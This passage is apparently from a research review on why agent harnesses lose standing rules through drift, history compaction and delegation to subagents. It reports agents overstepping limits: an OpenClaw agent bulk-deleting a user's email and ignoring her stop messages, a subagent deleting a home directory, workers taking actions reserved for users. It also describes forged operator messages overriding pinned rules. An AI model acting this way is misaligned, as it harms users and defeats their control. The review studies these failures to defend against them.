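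In one version, the rule was to make a payment service faster by reusing an earlier login check, and the comments argued for checking again before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth task. It was much less likely to break the opposite rule, which required the extra check, when the comments argued for speed. The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke either rule.

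This suggests that a default lasts longer when it agrees with the model's training. Running the extra check resembles a hard norm, while skipping it is a soft rule. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception in another version, where comments about data quality led it to break a privacy rule.

The comments also accumulated during the run, so by the ninth task the agent had seen more persuasion as well as more text. Without comments, violations were rare in most conditions. In some cases the drift was arguably an improvement, such as when an agent stopped obeying a rule to write passwords into the source code.

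### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models without any persuasion. In 4,416 trials, 12 models investigated a simulated server failure under eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules.

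Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, though it included the incident number in every report. The table compares turns 5 and 25 for the four models with separate data for each rule. Nearly every figure comes from 30 trials.

| Model | No bullet points | Include the incident number | End with the tag AUDIT-OK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
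| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage ran no trials without the rules, so it is uncertain how much of the bullet-point ban's effect lasted. If Mistral would always use bullet points without the ban, the ban kept about 45% of its turn-5 effect at turn 16 and 27% at turn 25. If Mistral would sometimes avoid them anyway, the ban kept less of its effect.

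The paper's title overstates these results. The ban on bullet points was the only instruction that all three of the less reliable models followed less often over time. Mistral also began using forbidden code blocks, but compliance with the bans on first-person pronouns and the word "however" stayed at 90% or higher. Qwen left out a required tag more than half the time from the start.

For the other eight models, the only data are on whether a report broke any of the eight rules. Without extra tools, Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate rose from 16% at turn 5 to 27% at turn 25, while GPT-4.1's fell from 10% to 3%. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5.

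To test whether extra text weakens the rules, Gamage also added 20 tool definitions for managing cloud servers, about 10,000 tokens. Across the trials, the number of tokens predicted failure, and the number of turns added nothing to the prediction. But in the two models that also received neutral tool definitions of similar length, the content of the cloud tools accounted for 62% and 100% of the added failures. Filler alone had relatively little effect, as in the trading simulation. The trials with the cloud tools were also among the longest, so token count may predict failure partly because longer trials contained more distracting content.

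These two models weren't among the four in the table, so the cause of Mistral's decline is less certain. Mistral may have been copying the bullet points in earlier replies. A reply that obeys the ban contains nothing as conspicuous to copy, whereas each incident number gives the model an example to follow. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of imitation from that of attention.

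The model also read the rules at turn 2 in a file called security_policy.txt, so they arrived as a tool result, which normally has less authority than a system prompt. And a model writing a long report has more reason to use bullet points than a model doing ordinary coding has to delete a folder. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would break a default against destructive commands after 25 turns.

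### Fifty turns of conversation

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of rules in 50-turn conversations. The rules, which included "All responses must be snarky" and a ban on pronouns, were extracted from real chats. A simulated user stated one or more rules and then asked everyday questions. An answer counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force at that point.

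| Rules in force | Average drop in accuracy, 11 models | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, growing to three | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | up to 12% |

The 63% drop is partly due to the scoring, since the first answer had to satisfy one rule and the last had to satisfy three. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall. The other ten models were open-weight, and some were small. When a conversation exceeded a model's context limit, the oldest turns dropped out, so a few models may have lost the rule itself.

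When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, average accuracy returned to its turn-1 level, even at turn 41. The models could therefore still follow a recent rule late in a long conversation. After the replacement, accuracy often fell faster than it had after the first turn.

This is a reason for concern about default instructions, since the system prompt is usually the oldest text in the request. But these rules came from users, and none of the conversations involved an agent using tools.

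### Remembering a rule without following it

An agent that breaks an old rule may have lost track of it, or may still be able to state it but fail to apply it. Zhu and Yuan (2026) distinguished these failures in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. They gave seven models one standing rule per conversation and checked the models' answers at five points between turns 3 and 12. Whenever an answer failed, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to list its active instructions.

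In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% with those excluded. Asking an agent whether it remembers its instructions is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

An answer also failed if it followed the rule but handled the user's request badly, so the 70 may include some answers that didn't break the rule. In a smaller check that scored the two separately, GPT-5.4 followed the rule in all ten answers but failed two of the requests. Recall can also understate compliance, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 once followed a rule but refused to state it when asked.

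The average success rate barely fell over these short conversations, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Two small extensions to turn 50 gave different results for GPT-5.4. In one, its score fell from 96% to 82.5%. The other used 12 rules about numbers, formats and logic. In that one, GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both turn 12 and turn 50, while the average for six models fell from 94.4% to 90.3%.

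All five failures on numerical rules at turn 50 involved counting something in the answer, such as words. Those models may have tried to follow the rule but miscounted, much as the agents in Huyut's simulated bank miscalculated deadlines.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of tool-using agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks required more steps, planning and memory failures, including forgotten constraints, became dominant. They used a language model to classify the failures from records of the runs, but it is hard to tell from such records whether an agent had forgotten a constraint or could still have stated it.

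GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the newest models in these experiments, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra. Fifty chat turns are also far fewer than the hundreds of tool calls an agent can make in several hours of coding. The results show that drift can occur with the instructions intact, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much a current coding agent would drift after a full day's work.

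### Do reminders help?

If recent instructions have more influence, a harness can repeat the important ones. Zhu and Yuan tested a single reminder message and a more elaborate method that restates the rule on every turn, rewrites it as a condition that can be checked, and retries an answer up to twice if it fails the check. These are the success rates at turn 12:

| Model | No reminder | Reminder message | Repeated rule with checks |
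|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |

Restating the rule alone produced 62% of the gain from the full method and lengthened the text by about 13%. The extra text is worthwhile for an unreliable model, but GPT-5.4 has little room to improve.

Outdated reminders can also do harm. In another test by Zhu and Yuan, the user changed or canceled the rule partway through. The models followed the old rule in 2.9% of cases with no reminder and in 74.3% when the harness kept repeating it. An updated reminder reduced the rate to zero.

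A harness that automatically repeats its defaults could therefore override the user's requests. If the default forbids code comments and the user asks for some, the next reminder may stop the agent from writing them. Repeating the exception "unless asked" along with the rule should help, but tracking which defaults the user has changed would be more reliable.

OpenDev avoids constant repetition by sending reminders only after particular events. For example, the agent gets a reminder when it tries to finish with items left on its to-do list, or when it has read five files in a row. OpenDev sends at most two reminders about unfinished items, because in earlier versions without limits, the agent sometimes got stuck responding to the reminders.

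The reminders arrive as user messages. Bui reports that in early experiments agents obeyed these noticeably more often than system messages, the opposite of what the instruction hierarchy would suggest. Placing a rule next to the decision it concerns may matter more than giving it a higher rank. Bui says the reminders resolved the failures they targeted but gives no failure rates.

Other evidence on reminders is less direct. *Omission Constraints Decay* recommends repeating prohibitions every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but describes no test of this. With the extra cloud tools, Qwen used forbidden bullet points in 90% of its reports at turn 5, so a reminder at turn 7 would come too late. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that goal reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced drift, and that drift leveled off even without them.

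Shen and colleagues used a second model to watch the agent and intervene when it seemed to lose sight of its goal. On seven sets of search questions, an untrained supervisor raised the score by 1.84 points. A trained one raised it by 6.66 points, intervening slightly less than once per task on average. The scores measure correct answers rather than obedience to standing rules, but they suggest that a supervisor needs some skill in deciding when to step in and what to say.

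### Wording defaults for long runs

Gamage's results suggest rewriting prohibitions as requirements where possible. "Never delete files without asking" could become "Before deleting anything, list the files and ask for approval." Each time the agent follows the second version, it leaves an example of compliance in the history, and the user can see when it skips the step.

The evidence for this is limited. The rule on bullet points already included a positive instruction, "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", yet models broke that prohibition more than any other. None of these studies compared the same rule phrased as a prohibition and as a positive instruction.

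The evidence for explicit instructions is stronger. The stronger wording in the trading simulation significantly reduced drift in all four models, whichever goal they had. A default that states when it applies and what the agent should do instead will probably remain effective longer than a general call for caution, although it may also be harder for users to override.

Maintainers also shouldn't assume that an agent that visibly follows one rule still follows the others. At turn 13, Mistral included the incident number in every report but used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them. Similarly, a coding agent might keep adding the required credit line to its commits after it stops obeying the ban on `git reset --hard`.

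A harness that requires the user's approval before running a command like that is more reliable than repeated reminders, because the requirement works equally well on the first turn and the five-hundredth.

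## What survives when an agent summarizes its history?

Compaction can remove an instruction from an agent's context altogether, whereas an agent that drifts still receives the instruction it breaks. A rule that appeared only in the older part of the history has no effect after compaction unless the summary repeats it.

### How compaction works

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Harnesses compact the agent's history before the window is full. By default, Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, starts compacting at 50% of the window, OpenClaw at 75% and Docker's agent program at 90%.

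*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method of summarizing an agent's history. The harness prompts the model to summarize its work so far, then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The system prompt survives word for word because the harness keeps it separate from the history. The user's messages are part of the history, so the model summarizes them too.

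OpenClaw's procedure has more steps, which OpenClaw's *Compaction* sets out as of November 2026:

1. The harness gives the agent a silent turn to save important notes to a memory file.
2. It sets aside the most recent messages, which stay word for word.
3. It sends the older history to a summarizer, by default the same model, in a request with at most 160,000 characters of conversation (about 40,000 tokens). If the history is longer, half of that space goes to its newest messages, a quarter to older user messages trimmed to 2,000 characters each, and the rest to the oldest messages and samples of what remains.
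4. It checks the summary's structure, pending requests and exact identifiers, and asks for a correction if the check fails.
5. It adds up to 6,000 characters of material copied without a model, including quotations from recent user messages.

With a million-token window, compaction starts at 750,000 tokens, so the summarizer may receive only about 5% of the history. Reserving space for user messages makes the summarizer more likely to receive a rule from hours earlier. But the check in step 4 doesn't cover standing rules, so a summary that omits "ask before deleting" can pass. The notes from step 1 may not help either, because if the agent saves the rule in a daily notes file, the rule won't be in the model's context again until the agent looks it up.

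### Violations before and after a summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how this affects behavior. Each session began with a rule, continued with routine work and ended with a request that the rule prohibited. For example, the rule might forbid emailing anyone outside the company, and the final request might be to email a contract to an outside lawyer. A program then checked whether the agent's tool call would have had the forbidden effect.

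The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, covering seven models, nine tasks and seven conditions, with three runs of each combination. The table shows violation rates for the three most relevant conditions and the persistence calculated from them.

| Model | No rule | Rule visible | Rule in compacted history | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 0.9 |
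| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | −0.6 |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 0.4 |

Across all seven models, the persistence is (47 − 30) / (47 − 0), so the rules kept about 36% of their effect. Kimi and DeepSeek broke the rules more often after compaction than when they had no rules at all. Chen attributes this to the summary presenting the forbidden action as ordinary pending work. That may be right, but each figure comes from 27 runs, and DeepSeek's increase from 10 violations to 16 could be due to chance.

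Whether an agent broke the rule depended mainly on whether the summary kept it. For five of the models, a language model judged that 90 compacted histories kept the rule and 315 left it out. Agents broke the rule in none of the runs in the first group and 38% of those in the second. Some of these runs included hostile text, which can bias a summary toward leaving a rule out. But a check of 81 runs without hostile text, using three judges, found similar violation rates of 0% and 40%.

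Chen also set a tight word limit for the summaries, which makes the 30% figure a poor estimate for ordinary use. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the rate was 28%. OpenClaw allows 16,000 characters by default, enough for a much fuller summary.

But real histories are much longer than Chen's, which ran to a few thousand tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted user constraints into histories of different lengths. In one set of agent sessions, about 90% of the constraints survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long. Survival fell as the history grew, because the summary stayed about the same length. At roughly 100,000 tokens, the tested methods kept an average of 17% across chat, tool use and research. A larger context window therefore makes compaction less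 frequent, but each summary has to leave out more.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In another of Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Salle and colleagues found a slower decline in OpenCode on a realistic task, in which agents rebuilt an existing program from scratch. The first user message contained three rules against cheating, including one against copying the original source code. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

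The loss is easy to miss in ordinary testing. Salle and colleagues found that task scores barely changed with the frequency of compaction for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to compare. An agent can reread its code from disk, but a rule the user typed exists only in the conversation. In real user sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

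### The model that writes the summary

GLM-5.1's perfect score in the main experiment could mean that it is a careful agent or that it writes careful summaries. Chen separated the two by having one model write the summary and another act on it. Each violation rate in the table is based on 15 runs.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
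| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules in about half of its runs when it worked from another model's summary. Averaged over agents, the violation rate changed by up to 51 points depending on the summarizer, from 9% to 60%. Averaged over summarizers, it changed by up to 26 points depending on the agent. The summarizer mattered more, but the agent also mattered, since Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

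OpenClaw lets users choose a separate summarization model, perhaps to save money. That choice could make an agent less obedient even if its prompt and the model that acts stay the same.

### Defaults that outlast the user's instructions

For default prompts, the most important result is that a rule's survival depends on where it is in the request. Chen tested this on three models by putting the same five organizational rules in different parts of the request and compacting the history.

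| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| User instruction | 50 points |

The design almost guarantees the zero, because the harness never compacted the system message and the models reliably followed rules they could see. But many real harnesses also leave the system message uncompacted, which gives the maintainers' text a protection that the user's messages lack.

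Suppose an OpenClaw user writes "ask me before archiving anything" and the agent then works for two hours. OpenClaw's Execution Bias section instructs the agent to finish the task. At first the model has both instructions, and a good model will stop and ask. If the agent later summarizes its history and leaves out the user's sentence, only the instruction to finish remains. The instruction hierarchy can't help, because it ranks only instructions that the model receives.

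Compaction can also cancel a permission. For example, a default prompt may forbid code comments unless the user asks for them. If the user asks at the start of the session and the first summary omits that request, the agent may revert to the default and stop writing comments.

One benefit of this protection is that OpenClaw's Safety section returns after every summary, so a long session can't push it out of the request. Compaction alone should leave the persistence of a system prompt default close to 1, though drift may still weaken it.

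### Soft rules and hard norms

Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model could learn only from its prompt. In Chen's main experiment, violations rose by an average of 50 points for the five soft rules and 6 points for the four hard norms.

| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Write email only in English | 67 points |
| Don't email outside the company | 62 points |
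| Use the approved channel for status reports | 43 points |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 points |
| Deploy only in the approved region | 33 points |
| Don't delete production data | 14 points |
| Don't read a private SSH key | 10 points |
| Don't disclose a Social Security number | 0 points |
| Don't disable audit logging | 0 points |

The models often refuse the last four actions even without instructions, so those rules had little effect to lose.

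A test that only checks whether an agent still refuses to reveal a Social Security number after compaction would miss most of the problem, because many of the instructions people give an agent resemble the soft rules. Deleting an email, for example, is normally helpful and becomes wrong only when the user has forbidden it.

### What current harnesses keep

OpenClaw puts SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md in the system prompt with every request, so these files don't depend on the summary. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* describes Hermes Agent similarly keeping its persona and project files in a stored system prompt. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in the conversation, where it would normally be summarized with everything else, but the harness reloads the main file afterwards.

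| Where the rule is | What happens at compaction |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's built-in sections | The harness sends them again in full |
| SOUL.md, AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md in OpenClaw | The harness sends them again, up to its size limits |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Claude Code reloads it |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule tied to certain files | Claude Code summarizes it with the rest of the conversation |
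| A skill that Claude Code has loaded | It returns, but the harness may shorten it or drop the oldest skills |
| An instruction in chat | The harness summarizes it, unless it is recent enough to keep or quote |

Anthropic advises moving any rule that must survive summarization into the main CLAUDE.md. If a team keeps "never edit these files by hand" in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md, the agent could lose that rule partway through a job. The rule presumably loads again when the agent next opens something in that folder, but the agent may plan its work before then.

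According to OpenClaw's *Compaction behavior and settings*, the harness repeats sections of AGENTS.md after a summary only if the user turns this setting on. The system prompt still contains the file when the setting is off. Turning it on adds a second, more recent copy of those sections, which might help against drift.

Agent libraries can leave more to the developer. Chen tested three of them with a rule in the conversation and DeepSeek V4 as the agent, using 20 runs for each. After compaction, the violation rate was 65% in LangGraph with a summarizing memory and 95% with the summarizer from LangMem, a related package. AutoGen, set to keep only the latest messages, dropped the rule every time and had a 100% violation rate. A method in Chen's own harness had no violations because it always kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule, along with the newest ones.

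### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting email belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction in the process.

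Her screenshots show the agent running commands to delete old messages in bulk while she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over about two minutes. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

There is good evidence that the agent acted against Yue's instructions, but accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher at a conference saying that it deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* more cautiously describes an attempt to delete emails and attributes the explanation to Yue.

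Compaction is a plausible cause, but Yue wasn't certain it was the whole cause. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but that she may have missed something and hadn't figured that part out. If such a line remained, the agent would have received it with every request, even after her own instruction disappeared.

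Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, which were only minutes old. The harness may not have passed them to the model until the agent finished what it was doing, but the screenshots don't show whether this happened.

Wang and colleagues later re-created the situation with a simulated inbox and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted user told the agent to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), close to Chen's 38% for missing rules. It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction.

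This makes Yue's explanation more credible, though it can't confirm what happened on her computer. OpenClaw is now designed to keep a copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions. That would probably help with an instruction like hers, which was part of the request. A rule from an earlier, unrelated conversation would have less protection.

### Pinning rules

Pinning means keeping a rule outside the history and inserting it word for word after every summary. Users can pin a rule themselves by putting it in AGENTS.md or the main CLAUDE.md, which gives it much the same protection as a built-in default.

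Chen tested an automatic version in which the harness stores the rules in a protected buffer and checks after each compaction that they are still in effect. Violations fell from 30% to 0%, and the pinned text took up only about 47 tokens. Pinning the rules didn't make the agents too cautious either. In a separate test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rules were in an uncompacted history.

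To pin rules automatically, a system first has to find them. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract the user's constraints and attach them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Telling the summarizer to preserve constraints kept fewer than 40% of them in ordinary chats. Neither approach can easily preserve a rule that nobody stated. For example, a user who has rejected the last three proposed deletions has shown a fairly clear preference without writing a sentence that could be pinned.

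A harness also has to detect when a rule no longer applies. Pinning every instruction indefinitely would keep the agent from forgetting rules, but it would also preserve obsolete ones, the same danger as with Zhu and Yuan's outdated reminders.

Restoring an instruction after a summary may not fully restore the behavior. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction immediately after the summary, the number of inbox sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one session without the restatement, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A pinned rule would then conflict with a summary that presents the forbidden action as the task.

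Someone can also forge a change to the rules. In Chen's tests, a message that impersonated the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rules raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labeling the rules as impossible to override from the conversation lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need to arrive through a trusted channel outside the text the model reads, because a model can't reliably distinguish the operator's messages from convincing fakes.

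## Do defaults reach subagents and later agents in a chain?

Delegation can drop an instruction much as compaction does. A subagent usually starts a new session without the parent agent's history. It receives its own system prompt, a task the parent writes, and any files the harness copies over. A default the parent follows may be missing from all of these.

### What an OpenClaw subagent receives

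OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 describes a "minimal" prompt for subagents. It keeps the Safety section and the sections on tools, the workspace and the sandbox, but leaves out those on messaging, memory and the user's identity. The harness adds only two of the user's files, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, and omits SOUL.md.

Subagents therefore don't receive the values written in the persona file, but they do receive the project's fixed text. At that time, SOUL.md contained the default rule to ask before public actions when in doubt, and AGENTS.md contained the rule against running destructive commands without asking. A subagent about to delete a folder would have a rule requiring it to ask, but one about to publish a blog post might not.

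This loss can be much larger if the user sets delegation to "prefer", because OpenClaw then tells the main agent to act as a coordinator and give subagents anything more involved than a direct reply. The persona still shapes the conversation with the user, but subagents that never received it do most of the work.

The July 2026 documentation has the same rule about files. In October, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* still described subagents as isolated by default and added that they don't get message-sending tools unless the user changes this. Subagents return their results to the parent for review. A parent with SOUL.md can reword a blunt report, but it can't undo an action the subagent has already taken.

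A third-party guide to the code, *openclaw context engineering* (2026), contradicts the documentation by listing SOUL.md among the files that subagents receive. The guide may describe a different release. The documentation probably better reflects what the maintainers intend, because they also keep the persona from subagents when OpenClaw runs on Codex's harness. Anyone with an important limit in SOUL.md should still capture a subagent's request to check that the limit is there, or copy it into AGENTS.md.

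### Claude Code, Codex and CrewAI

Claude Code does nearly the reverse. According to Claude Code's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent doesn't receive the main Claude Code system prompt, but it normally does receive the user's CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's example code-reviewing subagent has a two-sentence system prompt. Any safety text in the main prompt doesn't reach a subagent unless whoever defines the subagent repeats some of it.

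| Text | OpenClaw subagent | Claude Code subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' main prompt | A shorter version, with the Safety section | Not included |
| Project rules | AGENTS.md | CLAUDE.md, with some exceptions |
| Persona or output style | Not included | Not included |
| Parent's saved memory | Not included | Not included |
| Parent's conversation | Not included by default | Included only in a fork |

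The exceptions are Explore and Plan, two built-in subagents that research a codebase without editing it, and any custom subagent whose author turns CLAUDE.md off. Anthropic reasons that the main agent still has the file when it reads their results. That is enough for most rules about code, since these two subagents can't edit anything, but they won't see a rule about the research itself, such as ignoring a certain folder. Anthropic advises users to restate such rules when they ask for the work.

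A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's prompt and conversation. Built-in subagents also inherit permission rules, and when a background subagent needs approval, the request appears in the user's main session. A user who relies on approvals therefore keeps more protection after delegation than one who relies on prompt wording.

OpenClaw's setup with Codex partly shows what Codex's subagents inherit. OpenClaw sends TOOLS.md as standing developer instructions, which the subagents inherit. It sends SOUL.md as instructions for the current turn only, so that the subagents don't inherit it. Inheritance depends on how OpenClaw attaches each file, not on how important the file's contents are.

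CrewAI's 2025 release had little default guidance for agents to inherit, because the developer wrote each agent's description. A warning written for one agent presumably didn't apply to the others, so a developer who wanted every agent to ask before spending money had to include that instruction in each description.

### What the parent leaves out

If the harness doesn't copy something to a subagent, the parent agent has to include it in the task it writes. Default prompts often give the parent only general advice on what to include. The main agent in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, was told to give clear task descriptions and "Include relevant context". In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), it had the exact field names that the finished program needed to use but never passed them to a subagent.

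That figure is a lower bound on lost context, because forgotten user answers are harder to search for than field names. The losses were concentrated in compliance review tasks, where the affected builds scored an average of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

Even when every agent has the rules, some may lack the facts they need to apply them. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave agents simulated bank cases with the full policy manual in every prompt. A case might depend on a customer's date of birth, which could show that a match with a politically exposed person was a coincidence. The table gives the share of such facts that one agent discovered but that were lost in the handovers to the agent that had to act.

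| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Three agents in a fixed sequence | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| A coordinator with subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The figures for one agent are automatically zero because it has no other agent to pass the facts to. The agents were too cautious when the date of birth was lost and not cautious enough when a warning sign was lost. Both models are old, and they handled only 8 of 596 cases fully correctly, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Still, the experiment shows that copying a default into every subagent's prompt isn't always enough.

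### Requirements that turn into suggestions

A handover can also include a rule but weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor summary that nobody may send without security approval. The first agent notices that the approval is missing. In the handover, the approval is described as "a formality" that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the summary.

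Sun and colleagues included only cases in which the first agent had correctly identified the missing requirement, so any later failure came from the handover or from the agent that received it. One comparison used 48 cases for each kind of handover:

| Handover | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the requirement | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
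| Normal handover | 100% | 54.2% |
| Several handovers, compressed | 100% | 83.3% |
| Several handovers, heavily compressed | 100% | 79.2% |

Forbidden actions were more common with more handovers, but the wording and format changed too, so the number of handovers may not be the cause. In the longer chains, one model simulated every stage in a single reply. The receiving agent was also told to treat the handover as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, which probably raised the rate of forbidden actions. The study's AutoGen and LangGraph versions repeat the same staged handover and don't compare the libraries' defaults.

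The light summary row is the most worrying for anyone who tests only agents' actions, because a quarter of those handovers had damaged the requirement but no agent had yet acted on the damage. A less cautious agent later in the chain could receive the same text and act on it.

### Strong leads and weak workers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *MasDrift*, with working tools and no hostile text. In each of 600 office tasks, agents had to do some preparation but leave certain actions to the user. In one task, they had to check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing before the user approved it. They had access to the tools for issuing payments throughout.

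Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, groups of equal agents that passed work to one another in 0.7%, and groups with a supervisor in 11.7%. Supervised groups also completed more tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86% for the other arrangements. The rate of reserved actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three, though the groups with more levels also had more workers and more chances to use the tools.

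Xu and colleagues found that more than 70% of lost rules were dropped at the first handover, when the lead agent restated the user's request. Adding more levels of agents didn't consistently increase the losses. A maintainer with time to improve only one message should therefore start with the lead's first instructions to its subagents.

The lead and the workers can also contribute different parts of a failure. The table averages the results over the four supervised arrangements.

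| Lead | Workers | Rule weakened or lost | Reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Sol often left out the rule when it delegated tasks, but Sol workers rarely took actions the user had reserved. Nano workers did so more often. Pairing an expensive Sol lead with cheap Nano workers to save money was worse here than using Nano throughout.

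But lost rules can't explain all the violations. With three levels of supervision, Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the model judging the handovers found the rule weakened or lost in only 1.3%. That judge caught 83% of the losses people had identified in a test sample, so it would have to have missed far more here to account for the difference. Most of those workers probably received the rule and broke it anyway, perhaps because a narrow assignment made finishing the job seem more important.

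The *MasDrift* paper also recounts a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behavior and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system. The account doesn't include the subagent's instructions, so a default may not have reached the subagent, or the subagent may have ignored one. In either case, a sandbox limited to the project folder would have contained the damage.

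In these tasks, the rules came from the user, and the lead had to pass them on. A default in the fixed part of a subagent's prompt reaches the subagent whatever the lead passes on. As with compaction, the maintainers' text can stay intact while the user's limits disappear.

### Continuing a weaker agent's work

Unlike an ordinary subagent, a fork inherits the parent's mistakes along with its instructions. So does a new model when a user switches models in the middle of a session. Menon and colleagues tested this in the trading simulation, where newer models had kept to their goal under direct pressure.

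They let GPT-4o mini manage the portfolio for 30 quarters, during which emails and news drew it away from maximizing profits. A newer model then received that history and traded for 10 more quarters, with the profit goal still in its system prompt. The drift score for each quarter was:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

The score ranges from 0, when everything is in the right stocks, to 1, when everything is in the wrong ones. A portfolio with 20% in the wrong stocks scores 0.2.

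Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. In one run, Qwen described a renewable energy stock as "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability", which was not in its instructions. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually recognized the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

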